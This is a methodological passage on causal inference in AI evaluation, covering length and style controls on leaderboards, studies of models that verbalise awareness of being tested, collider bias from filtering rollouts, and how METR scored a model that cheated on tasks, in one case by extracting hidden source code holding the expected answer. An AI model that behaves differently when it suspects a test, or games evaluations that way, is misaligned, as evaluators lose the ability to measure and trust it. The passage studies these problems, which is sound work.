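The controlled direct effect is the effect of the treatment when the mediator is held at one chosen value v for every case:

CDE(v) = P(Y = 1 | do(F = 1, V = v)) − P(Y = 1 | do(F = 0, V = v)).

It can differ from one value of v to another. Suppose that, with no VEA in the reasoning, the model refuses 30% of requests when the feature is high and 10% when it is low, but that with VEA it refuses 60% either way. Then CDE(0) is 20 points and CDE(1) is zero. A regression on F and V without their product would blend the two into a single number. (A natural direct effect instead leaves V at whatever value it would have taken in each rollout with F = 0.)

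The controlled direct effect is the right target when the mediator will be fixed in practice. If a developer plans to train a model never to mention tests, the evaluator needs CDE(0), the feature's effect on refusal when the model writes no VEA. The controlled direct effect is also a sensible target when the path through the mediator reflects a fault in the measurement, such as a judge that gives longer answers higher scores. The total effect is the right target when the evaluator wants to know how refusals would change if the feature were suppressed and the model's output were otherwise unconstrained.

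### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Automatic benchmarks provide a well-known case of deliberate control for a mediator. In AlpacaEval, a model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that it prefers the model's answer, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), telling the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

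The treatment here is which model wrote the answer, length is a mediator, and the judge's preference is the outcome. Leaving out the constant terms for the baseline, the regression for each model is

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(θ + φ tanh(ΔL / s) + ψγ_x).

θ is the model's general strength. ΔL is its answer's length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so making an already much longer answer longer still has little effect. The last term allows for the difficulty γ_x of instruction x, which the choice of model cannot affect and which serves to make the estimate more precise.

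Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the instructions. This estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They say work on the controlled direct effect inspired the method, which holds the mediator, the difference in length, at zero.

The adjustment made the benchmark harder to game. The baseline model's rate now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, standard and verbose instructions. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous models. The benchmark's rank correlation with it rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although a bootstrap test of the improvement gave p = 0.07. The Arena ranking was not adjusted for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that the automatic judge had favoured length more than people do. It provides little evidence about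 whether the adjusted rate measures quality apart from length.

Whether length should be controlled at all is open to dispute, because an answer may be longer for the very reason that it is better. Let A = 1 for the model under test and 0 for the baseline, let C be useful content and L length, and suppose that

C = 0.3A + e₁

L = 0.5A + 0.6C + e₂

Y = 0.1A + 0.4L + 0.5C + e₃,

where the errors are independent, e₁ has variance 1 and e₂ has variance 0.64. Holding length fixed, the model's advantage is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, since better content still counts in its favour. A regression on A and L gives only 0.046. Content raises both length and preference, so the regression gives length some of the credit that belongs to content. Adding C to the regression does not solve the problem, because it removes the model's advantage in content and leaves 0.1.

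An evaluator who could measure content would need two steps. First, regressing Y on A, L and C gives the correct coefficient for length, 0.4. Then, subtracting 0.4L from Y and regressing the result on A alone gives a coefficient of 0.25 for A.

Dubois and colleagues exploited this weakness by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The plain win rate of these mostly useless answers was 3.7%. An unregularised version of the regression attributed the poor results to the answers' shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Penalising large values of φ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain rate.

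Even a perfect estimate at equal length would not suit some uses. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation of their method the assumption that people want such a comparison. Users sometimes specify a length, and meeting it is then part of the task. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* therefore proposes a reward model that separates preferences about meaning from requirements about length.

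### How leaderboards adjust for style

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar adjustment in August 2024. Its scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression in which the probability that one model beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*) added four style features to this regression: the differences between the two answers in length and in numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500.

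Length had by far the largest coefficient of the four. With the controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

In a causal graph, the length of an answer isn't a confounder, because the model determines the length and not the reverse. Li and colleagues call it one, but add that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. They also acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality, as when an answer to a reasoning question explains its steps.

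Arena was still maintaining a style-controlled table for text in 2026. In the discussion thread *Text style control is out of sync*, a user pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the table, and a member of Arena's staff updated it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena has added a term to the regression for each bias.

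The objection about length does not apply to either term. The side of the screen an answer appears on is unrelated to its quality. The match with the earlier organisation depends partly on which model is answering, so it is technically a mediator, but few people would count it as a merit of the answer.

Loading time is a harder case. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and the time each answer takes to load. Users preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of thoroughness. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh. With all three controls, it ranked third.

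Extended thinking causes the delay and may also improve the answer. If it does, the regression attributes some of that improvement to the delay rather than to the model. This is consistent with the report's data, in which the thinking versions of Claude models beat the standard versions on difficult prompts. But most prompts on the leaderboard were easy, and thinking made little difference on those.

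### Setting the mediator

A regression that controls for VEA is valid only if no unrecorded factor causes both VEA and the answer. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) avoided part of this problem by adding VEA to models' reasoning or removing it. They tested eight open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-32b, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b.

Each model answered four benchmarks of 500 items. One scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4, and another offered choices in which misaligned behaviour would help the model to reach its goal. The third posed moral dilemmas, and the fourth asked for opinions on political statements. Three designs compared answers to the same prompt with and without VEA:

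| Design | Reasoning with VEA | Reasoning without VEA |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Rollouts in which VEA appeared unprompted | The other rollouts among ten on the same prompt |
| Injection | A sentence about being evaluated, inserted into reasoning that had no VEA | A sentence about the model's own thinking, unrelated to evaluation, inserted at the same point |
| Removal | Reasoning resampled from just after the first VEA sentence | Reasoning cut before that sentence and resampled until it finished without VEA |

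The measure of effect was Cohen's ω. If q_k is the share of answers in category k without VEA, and p_k is the share with it, then

ω = √(Σ_k (p_k − q_k)² / q_k).

Changing an even split to 55% and 45% gives an ω of 0.1. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 is a medium one. A small change in a rare category can also produce a high ω. For example, if 1.4% of answers are harmful without VEA and 5.1% are harmful with it, ω is about 0.31.

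When results were pooled over models, injecting the sentence about a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect on any benchmark (ω at most 0.06). Removal gave an ω of at most 0.12. The on-policy differences were at most 3.7 percentage points, with ω up to 0.31, and appeared mainly on the safety benchmark.

Each design estimates something different. The on-policy comparison holds the prompt fixed, which removes confounding by blatancy or topic, but not by what the model wrote earlier in the same rollout, which plays the role of U above. Knecht and colleagues also kept only the majority answer to each prompt in each condition. If VEA raised the refusal rate on a prompt from 60% to 90%, the majority answer would usually be a refusal in both conditions, so the comparison would miss most of the change.

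Injection intervenes directly on V. It estimates the total effect of adding one sentence at one place and letting the model write the rest. The neutral sentence matters because inserting any foreign text into a model's reasoning may change its answer. The estimate applies to reasoning that originally had no VEA, and the models might have reacted differently to sentences they wrote themselves.

The removal design is harder to interpret. Many resampling attempts produced VEA again, and the procedure often reached its limit of 20 attempts. The reasoning that eventually finished without VEA was selected in a way that the control reasoning was not, so the difference between the two conditions mixes the effect of removing VEA with the effect of choosing unusual continuations.

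The three designs concern the arrow V → Y, so at most they show how much of the effect of the feature F could pass through the written sentence. They don't estimate F's effect itself. In the refusal example from the first section, the route through the sentence contributed 0.5 × 0.20 = 10 points. If VEA raised refusals by only 2 points, that route would contribute 1 point, and F's direct effect of 10 points would be unchanged. Heidari and colleagues found a weak relation between their internal direction and what models wrote, so it is risky to treat a change in the words as a change in the awareness. Knecht and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to verbalised awareness.

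### Where the sentence goes and which model reads it

On the political benchmark, inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning moved answers towards non-committal positions by 11.3 points (ω = 0.27), while inserting it a third of the way in had almost no effect (ω = 0.01). Knecht and colleagues conclude that models settle on an answer early and that later VEA reflects the answer without causing it.

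The first half of that explanation fits the results well, but the second half needs more evidence. A sentence that has no effect on the answer isn't necessarily a result of the answer, since both could come from the model's first reading of the prompt. When naturally occurring VEA appears partway through the reasoning, the later position is probably the better guide to how much it matters. The earlier position shows how much effect the idea of a test can have before the model has written anything else.

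The pooled figures also hide differences between models. Qwen3-32b accounted for most of the effect on safety, where ω was below 0.08 for each of the other seven models. On the political benchmark, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers while the other models that changed became more non-committal, so these movements partly cancelled in the average.

VEA may have a larger effect on harder prompts. An earlier study by Aranguri and Bloom found that VEA sentences changed how often Kimi K2.5 complied on FORTRESS, a set of harmful jailbreak-style requests. Kimi K2.5 was also one of the seven models for which Knecht and colleagues found almost no effect on the safety benchmark they used. The models they tested rarely gave unsafe answers on that benchmark, which left little room for VEA to make them safer. Both findings may therefore hold for the prompts each study used.

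### Two kinds of test under one label

Using a single variable for VEA assumes that every mention of a test has roughly the same effect. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined this assumption in Qwen3-32B, which accounted for most of the safety effect above. They took the 55 FORTRESS prompts that produced the most VEA and sampled 500 rollouts on each. A language-model grader then sorted the VEA by whether it referred to a test of the model's capabilities (such as following instructions) or of its safety (such as whether it would refuse).

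| VEA in the rollout | Rollouts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| Capability framing | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| Safety framing | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both framings | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| Unspecified test | 1,103 | 77.2% |

These are associations, and some prompts produce one framing more often than the other. To estimate the effect of the framing itself, Zhuang and Aranguri took one rollout without VEA on each of 52 prompts, replaced a randomly chosen sentence of its reasoning with one about a test, and sampled 50 continuations.

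With the generic sentence "Wait, the user might be testing me", the model refused 58.7% of the time. Wording about its ability to follow complex instructions lowered this to 48.8%, and wording about its ability to refuse raised it to 70.7%. (The paper's main text sometimes describes these shifts as changes in compliance with the signs reversed, but its tables record refusals.)

Ten of the eleven specific sentences moved refusals in the expected direction relative to the generic one. The exception, about whether the model could "generate such content", was meant as a capability framing but raised refusals by 2.9 points. Three of the six safety sentences had effects too small to distinguish from zero, and one of the two strongest came close to explicitly suggesting a refusal. The 21.9-point gap between the two extreme wordings shrank to 4.6 points without the 21 most influential of the 52 prompts.

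If VEA comes in two versions, its average effect is qδ_c + (1 − q)δ_s, where q is the share with a capability framing and δ_c and δ_s are the effects of the two framings. Relative to the generic sentence, the two most extreme wordings have effects of −9.9 and +12.0 points. A mixture of 55% the first and 45% the second would have an average effect of almost zero, even though each version changes the model's behaviour considerably.

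Whether the two framings cancel depends on what they are compared with. Rollouts without VEA on the same 52 prompts ended in refusal 36.3% of the time, less often than after either wording. Compared with those rollouts, both framings appear to raise refusals, and a mixture of them would too. It is uncertain how much of the increase comes from the mention of a test, because the experiment had no neutral inserted sentence like the one Knecht and colleagues used. Opposite framings therefore poorly explain the near-zero safety effects in the other seven models, unless a capability framing makes those models refuse less than they would with no mention of a test.

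The mixture can also change between experimental conditions. Steering Qwen3-32B towards evaluation awareness raised the share of VEA with a capability framing from 28.9% to 57.0%, and lowered the share with a safety framing from 43.9% to 19.4%. If every category kept the refusal rate in the table, this change alone would lower the refusal rate among rollouts with VEA from about 66% to 54%. An evaluator who recorded only whether VEA was present could mistake this drop for a change in how the model responds to a suspected test.

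### Controlling for what the model writes next

Zhuang and Aranguri also tried removing VEA that the model had produced itself. For each rollout, they sampled continuations from just before and just after the VEA sentence. In about two-thirds of the continuations that started before it, the model wrote VEA again, often in the next sentence.

Cutting the sentence changes whether VEA appears later, so later VEA is a post-treatment variable. Comparing only the continuations with no further VEA therefore doesn't give a clean contrast between one mention of a test and none, although it may seem to. The paper's counts show what happens when an evaluator splits the data by later VEA. The rows for all continuations are weighted averages of the two rows above them.

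| Framing of the original sentence | Continuations | Refusal rate, sentence kept | Refusal rate, sentence cut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No later VEA | 44.9% | 32.9% | +12.0 points |
| Capability | Later VEA | 46.5% | 54.0% | −7.5 points |
| Capability | All | 45.5% | 45.7% | −0.2 points |
| Safety | No later VEA | 75.1% | 67.2% | +7.9 points |
| Safety | Later VEA | 71.7% | 76.3% | −4.6 points |
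| Safety | All | 74.6% | 73.5% | +1.1 points |

Across all continuations, keeping the sentence makes almost no difference compared with letting the model continue from the point before it. This total effect is small partly because the model often writes a replacement, so it does not show what would happen if the model never mentioned a test.

The comparison without later VEA does not answer that question, because the two groups differ in more than the sentence. When the sentence is kept, most continuations contain no further VEA, perhaps because the model has already made the point. When it is cut, the continuations without VEA are the minority in which the model never took up the idea of a test, and the model may have been likely to comply in these anyway. Zhuang and Aranguri's own estimates of the two contrasts are smaller, at 0.8 points for capability framings and 3.9 for safety framings,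 and they decline to interpret either as causal for the same reason.

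## Colliders and filters that create an association

In Zhuang and Aranguri's continuations, later VEA is a collider, because it depends both on whether the original sentence stays and on how inclined the model already was to think about tests. Splitting the continuations by later VEA therefore creates an association between these two causes, which distorts the comparison of refusal rates.

The same bias can arise even if the analyst never splits the data or runs a regression. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* (2018) gives the example of ear and throat infections that occur independently and a clinic that treats both. Suppose that 10% of people have each infection, and that the clinic sees everyone with at least one infection and nobody else. In the whole population, the chance of a throat infection is 10% with or without an ear infection. At the clinic, every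 patient without an ear infection has a throat infection, compared with 10% of patients with an ear infection. A researcher who collected data only at the clinic would find a strong negative association between the two infections.

Leaving cases out is a form of conditioning, as the term is defined in the glossary of *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* (2008). *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) applies the point to large health studies, which people may decline to join or may leave early. It challenges the widespread assumption that an unrepresentative sample distorts estimates of how common a disease is but has little effect on associations.

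Evaluators of language models drop cases too, such as answers that a parser can't read, runs that time out and incoherent steered outputs. The comparison will usually be biased if the treatment affects which cases remain and another variable affects both which cases remain and the outcome. Assigning the treatment at random does not prevent this, because the cases are dropped afterwards.

### Dropping rollouts that mention a test

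An evaluator may want to exclude rollouts in which the model writes that it is being tested, because they seem a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. Feng and colleagues, for instance, restrict one of their analyses to questions without this verbalised evaluation awareness (VEA).

Suppose an evaluator steers a model away from evaluation awareness in 1,000 randomly chosen rollouts, leaves another 1,000 unsteered, and records whether the model acts harmfully. Half the prompts in each arm make the model suspicious. The model acts harmfully in 10% of suspicious rollouts and 40% of the others, with or without steering. Suspicious rollouts contain VEA 80% of the time without steering and 20% of the time with it, and the other rollouts never contain VEA. Among suspicious rollouts, harm is equally common with and without VEA.

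| Arm | Suspicion | Rollouts | Harmful | Rollouts without VEA | Harmful, without VEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Yes | 500 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Unsteered | No | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Steered | Yes | 500 | 50 | 400 | 40 |
| Steered | No | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |

Over all rollouts, the model acts harmfully 25% of the time in both arms. If the evaluator drops rollouts with VEA, the rate is 210/600 = 35% without steering and 240/900 = 26.7% with it. Steering therefore appears to reduce the rate by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 13.1). More rollouts would narrow this interval without removing the bias.

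The graph is steering → VEA ← suspicion → harm. The path is closed at VEA until the filter opens it. Before filtering, suspicious rollouts make up half of each arm. Afterwards, they make up 16.7% of the unsteered arm and 44.4% of the steered arm, because steering saved many of them from exclusion. Suspicion lowers harm by 30 points, so the false effect is

−0.30 × (0.444 − 0.167) = −0.083.

This is the omitted-variable formula, with suspicion as the omitted variable. Randomisation had balanced suspicion between the arms, but the filter made it a confounder.

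The same filter can hide a real increase in harm. Suppose steering raised harm by 8 percentage points in both suspicious and unsuspicious rollouts. The full data would show a rise from 25% to 33%, but the filtered rates would be 35.0% without steering and 34.7% with it. The evaluator would conclude that the model behaves equally well when it is less aware of being tested.

In the original example, controlling for VEA in a regression instead of dropping rollouts gives a coefficient of −6.8 points. The arms differ by 8.3 points among rollouts without VEA and by 0 points among rollouts with it, and least squares averages the two differences with weights of 360 and 80.

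The simplest solution is to analyse every rollout. If only the filtered file survives but it records suspicion, the evaluator can compare the arms separately for suspicious and unsuspicious rollouts, where the rates are 10% and 40% in both arms. The evaluator can also use inverse probability weighting, which gives the remaining rollouts more weight to make up for similar ones that the filter removed. The filter kept one in five suspicious rollouts in the unsteered arm and four in five in the steered arm, so these get weights of 5 and 1.25. Both arms then return to 25%.

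### How much bias a filter creates

Some filters don't cause this problem. If steering had no effect on VEA, dropping rollouts with VEA would remove the same share of suspicious rollouts from each arm. The harm rate would change because fewer of the remaining rollouts would be suspicious, but it would still be equal in the two arms.

Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, give a formula for the bias when an analyst keeps only one value of a two-valued collider. Let Z = 1 for steering, Y = 1 for harm and K = 1 for a rollout that the evaluator keeps, and write

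log P(K = 1 | Z, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁Z + δ₂Y + δ₃ZY.

The odds ratio between steering and harm among the kept rollouts equals the odds ratio among all rollouts multiplied by exp(δ₃). Filtering therefore biases the odds ratio only when steering multiplies the chance of being kept by different factors for harmful and harmless rollouts.

In the example, the filter keeps 84% of harmful rollouts and 52% of harmless ones without steering, and 96% and 88% with steering. So exp(δ₃) = (0.96/0.88) / (0.84/0.52) = 0.675. The odds ratio is 1 in the full data and (240/660) / (210/390) = 0.675 in the filtered data.

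Keeping only the rollouts *with* VEA would cause no bias here. Steering cuts the chance of VEA to a quarter, from 16% to 4% for harmful rollouts and from 48% to 12% for harmless ones, so δ₃ is zero. The harm rate among the rollouts kept is 10% in both arms. The absence of bias depends on the invented numbers, particularly on unsuspicious rollouts never containing VEA. If the treatment has an effect, the filter can still distort the ratio of the two harm rates even when δ₃ is zero, though it leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

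The formula also matters for inverse probability weighting. Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that analysts often predict selection with a simple logistic model that has no interaction between treatment and outcome. Weights from such a model may leave much of the bias in place.

### Principal strata

The evaluator may still want to know what steering does when the model would not have mentioned a test anyway. To define these rollouts, let V(0) be whether a rollout would contain VEA without steering, and V(1) whether it would with steering. Statisticians call the groups defined by the pair (V(0), V(1)) principal strata.

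| Stratum | V(0) | V(1) | Share of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEA in neither arm | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| VEA in both arms | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Steering removes VEA | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| Steering adds VEA | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The shares come from the example and the added assumption that steering never produces VEA in a rollout that would otherwise have had none. Steering can change whether VEA appears but not the pair of potential values, so a stratum acts like a pre-treatment variable, and randomisation balances it between the arms. In the first two strata, VEA status would be the same with or without steering, so steering's effect there cannot come from changing whether VEA appears.

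The filter gave a misleading comparison because the two groups contained different mixtures of strata. The 600 unsteered rollouts without VEA all belong to the first stratum and have a harm rate of 35%. The 900 steered rollouts without VEA include 600 from that stratum and 300 from which steering removed VEA. Those 300 are all suspicious and have a harm rate of 10%, which lowers the steered group's average to 26.7%.

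Nobody can tell which 600 of those 900 rollouts belong to the first stratum, because each rollout ran in only one arm and shows only one of its two potential values. If all 240 harmful actions came from the first stratum, its harm rate would be 40%, and if they all came from the other 300 rollouts, its rate would be zero. The effect in the first stratum could be anything from −35 to +5 points. To narrow the range, the evaluator needs a record of which rollouts were suspicious and another assumption, such as that suspicious rollouts behave alike whether or not they express the suspicion.

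Running every prompt in both arms does not by itself solve the problem, because the second rollout is a new random sample. A prompt usually has a probability of producing VEA in each arm, rather than a fixed status. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the status becomes almost fixed and the evaluator can observe both values, but the result then applies only to text generated that way.

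Sampling noise makes it hard to sort prompts into strata. With five rollouts per arm, a prompt with a 10% chance of VEA in each arm will show no VEA in any of the ten rollouts 35% of the time. A rule that required equal VEA counts in the two arms would reject 75% of prompts with a 50% chance of VEA in each arm, even though steering has no effect on them.

The original bias can also return if suspicion varies randomly between rollouts of the same prompt. Suppose it arises in half the rollouts on every prompt. The evaluator runs each prompt once per arm and keeps the pair only if neither rollout contains VEA. Both arms then contain the same prompts, but the harm rates are again 35% and 26.7%. This is because suspicion probably never arose in an unsteered rollout without VEA, while in a steered one it may have arisen without being verbalized.

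Using separate rollouts for sorting and measurement avoids this. The evaluator uses a first batch to find prompts that rarely produce VEA in either arm, then runs a second batch on those prompts and must keep every rollout, including the ones that contain VEA. Sorting errors change which prompts the result applies to, but the comparison between arms remains fair. The comparison estimates steering's effect on prompts that rarely produce VEA, which differs slightly from its effect on rollouts that would never contain VEA.

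### Three ways to score a run that cheats

Capability tests raise the same question about which runs to keep. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating runs.

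| Scoring of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule for handling cheating runs estimates a different quantity. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, cheats successfully in six runs, solves it honestly in one and fails without cheating in three. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 25% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. In general, if s is the share of honest successes and c the share of successful cheating runs, the three rates are s, s / (1 − c) and s + c.

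If cheating counts as failure, the success rate estimates how often the model completes the task by permitted means, given its tendency to cheat under those instructions. This can understate the model's ability, because it may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. If cheating counts as success, the rate estimates how often the model gets a passing score by any means. This overstates its ability at the intended task, although finding an exploit may take considerable skill.

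If we discard the runs in which the model cheated, we estimate its success rate only on the runs in which it didn't. This equals its honest success rate only if it would have succeeded as often on the discarded runs without cheating. If the model tends to cheat when it is stuck, the remaining runs are mostly those that were going well, and the estimate is too high. If it looks for an exploit first and solves the task honestly only when it finds none, the bias could go either way.

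Discarding attempts in which the model cheats also selects which tasks stay in the estimate. If the model cheats in every attempt at a task, c = 1 and the second rate is 0/0, so the task drops out. METR found that discarding left no data for several informative long tasks. Even after a revision in January, the suite had only 31 tasks that METR (2026) estimated would take people eight hours or more. The interval after discarding extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

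The tasks that disappear depend on the model's behaviour, so two models scored this way may have horizons based on different sets of tasks. Each set would be missing the tasks that its model found easiest to exploit or hardest to solve honestly. Comparing the two horizons would condition on cheating, which is an effect of both the model and the task.

To find out what the model could do without cheating, an evaluator has to prevent the cheating, for example by fixing the exploitable bugs and running the tasks again. This sets cheating to zero in every run, as a controlled direct effect requires. Changing the instructions might also work, since METR believes the wording affects how often models cheat, but new wording could affect performance in other ways.

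METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In November, METR published newer capability results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. With more long tasks, losing a few of them matters less, but the remaining ones are still a selected set.

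### Colliders that precede the treatment

VEA and cheating both occur after the treatment. Controlling only for what the treatment cannot affect would exclude such variables, but a variable that precedes the treatment can also be a collider.

Suppose a judge rates how suspicious each prompt looks before the model sees it. The rating M depends on how much the prompt's format resembles a benchmark, U, and how dangerous its topic is, W. The format affects the evaluation-awareness feature F but not refusal, while the topic affects refusal Y but not the feature. The feature itself has no effect on refusal. The only path between F and Y is

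F ← U → M ← W → Y.

This path is closed at M, so regressing Y on F alone correctly gives zero. Controlling for M opens the path. Among prompts with the same rating, one that looks more like a benchmark tends to have a less dangerous topic, so a high feature value goes with fewer refusals. The resulting error is called M-bias because the graph looks like the letter M when U and W are drawn above the other variables.

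Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust*, work out its size in linear models. Give every variable a variance of 1, and let a, b, c and d be the effects of U on F, U on M, W on M and W on Y. Then Cov(F, M) = ab, Cov(M, Y) = cd and Cov(F, Y) = 0. The coefficient of F in a regression on F and M is

[Cov(F, Y) − Cov(F, M) Cov(M, Y)] / [1 − Cov(F, M)²] = −abcd / [1 − (ab)²].

If all four effects are 0.5, the false effect is −0.0625 / 0.9375 = −0.067. An evaluator would need about 900 prompts before it was typically two standard errors from zero.

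The bias is small because it is roughly a product of four numbers below 1. It would involve only three arrows if we conditioned on a variable that the treatment directly changes. If F affected M with a coefficient of 0.5, and the other two effects stayed at 0.5, the bias would be −0.125 / 0.75 = −0.167, two and a half times as large.

### The dispute over pre-treatment variables

M-bias is central to a dispute between followers of Pearl and of the statistician Donald Rubin. Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum advise analysts to adjust for all recorded pre-treatment variables. A randomised experiment balances these variables between its arms on average, and they want an observational study to come as close to that balance as possible. Adjusting for each additional variable also seems to make it more plausible that treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases with the same recorded values.

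Pearl and others reply that whether a variable is safe to control for depends on the causal graph, not just on whether it occurs before the treatment. Pearl's example is a study of smoking and lung cancer that adjusts for seat-belt use. Attitudes to social norms might affect both smoking and seat-belt use, while attitudes to health and safety might affect both seat-belt use and lung cancer. If the two attitudes are independent and the graph has no other arrows, adjusting for seat-belt use creates an association between smoking and lung cancer where none existed.

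Pearl acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption here but recommends caution even if it holds only approximately. Rubin considers an exact M-structure very rare and compares it to a cone balanced on its point. Ding and Miratrix add that attitudes to health probably affect smoking directly, which would make those attitudes a confounder.

They also calculate the bias when the structure is not exact. In each case in the table below, all the arrows have the same strength, either 0.2 or 0.5. The true effect is zero, so every number is a bias. The figures for 0.5 come from applying their formulas.

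| Structure | Arrows 0.2, unadjusted | Arrows 0.2, adjusted for M | Arrows 0.5, unadjusted | Arrows 0.5, adjusted for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact M-structure | 0 | −0.0016 | 0 | −0.067 |
| U and W have a correlation of 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.050 | −0.044 |
| M also affects treatment and outcome | 0.056 | −0.0017 | 0.500 | −0.143 |

Adjustment is worse only in the first row. A correlation of 0.2 between the hidden causes is enough to make adjustment slightly better, and it is much better when M is also a confounder. Blatancy had this double role in the larger graph from the section on confounders. Adjusting for it alone left some bias there, but leaving it out would usually have been worse.

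Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting for all pre-treatment variables is reasonable in linear systems except in extreme cases. They cite a simulation study by Liu and colleagues in which M-bias was small in most of 178 scenarios unless M was very strongly associated with the hidden causes. When M is also a confounder and all six arrows are equally strong, adjusting for M gives less bias than not adjusting over 74.9% of the possible range of strengths. Real graphs need not be spread evenly over that range, so the probability that adjustment is the better choice in a real study may differ from 74.9%.

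The argument that exact M-structures are rare is weaker for language models. In studies of people, two background traits are almost never independent, but an evaluator who pairs formats and topics at random makes them independent by design. The relationships can also be nearly deterministic, because a judge may follow a fixed rubric and a prompt largely determines the model's internal state. If a and d are 0.9 and b and c are 0.7, the bias is −0.66, about ten times the earlier figure.

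In such an experiment, the evaluator also knows each prompt's format and topic and doesn't need the judge's rating. Adding either the format or the topic to the regression alongside the rating would close the path again. A rule by VanderWeele and Shpitser, which Ding and Miratrix discuss, leads to a similar choice when the graph is only partly known. The rule is to control for every pre-treatment variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. The judge's rating never reaches the model and causes neither, so the rule excludes it but would include blatancy.

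Rubin and Rosenbaum's advice covers only variables that describe cases before treatment. Steering may have removed VEA from some rollouts, so neither side of the dispute supports dropping rollouts based on VEA.

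## Noisy controls, amplified bias and precision

Controlling for a confounder removes all the bias it causes only if the evaluator measures it without error. Usually the evaluator has only an inexact measure, such as a judge's rating of how blatant each prompt is.

The linear example from the section on confounders shows how much the error matters. In that example, F = 0.8D + e₁ and Y = 0.3F + 0.5D + e₂, and D and F each have variance 1. The true effect of F on Y is 0.3, and the slope without controls is 0.7. Suppose the evaluator cannot record D and instead records D* = D + e, where e has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. Half the variance of D* comes from D, so D* has a reliability of 0.5.

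To find the slope with D* as the control, we need the best linear prediction of D from F and D*, written pF + qD*. Least squares chooses p and q so that the prediction has the same covariance with F, and with D*, as D itself has:

p + 0.8q = 0.8

0.8p + 2q = 1.

The solution is p = 0.588 and q = 0.265. Substituting the prediction for D in the equation for Y gives F a coefficient of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.588 = 0.59. The bias falls only from 0.40 to 0.29 because true blatancy still varies among prompts with the same rating, and the more blatant ones tend to have higher feature values.

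Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, give the general formula. If g and h are the confounder's standardised effects on the treatment and the outcome, and r is the reliability of its measure, the remaining bias is

gh(1 − r) / (1 − g²r).

With g = 0.8 and h = 0.5, the slope is 0.46 at a reliability of 0.8 and 0.39 at a reliability of 0.9, which is still almost a third too high.

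### Why a larger sample makes the false finding more certain

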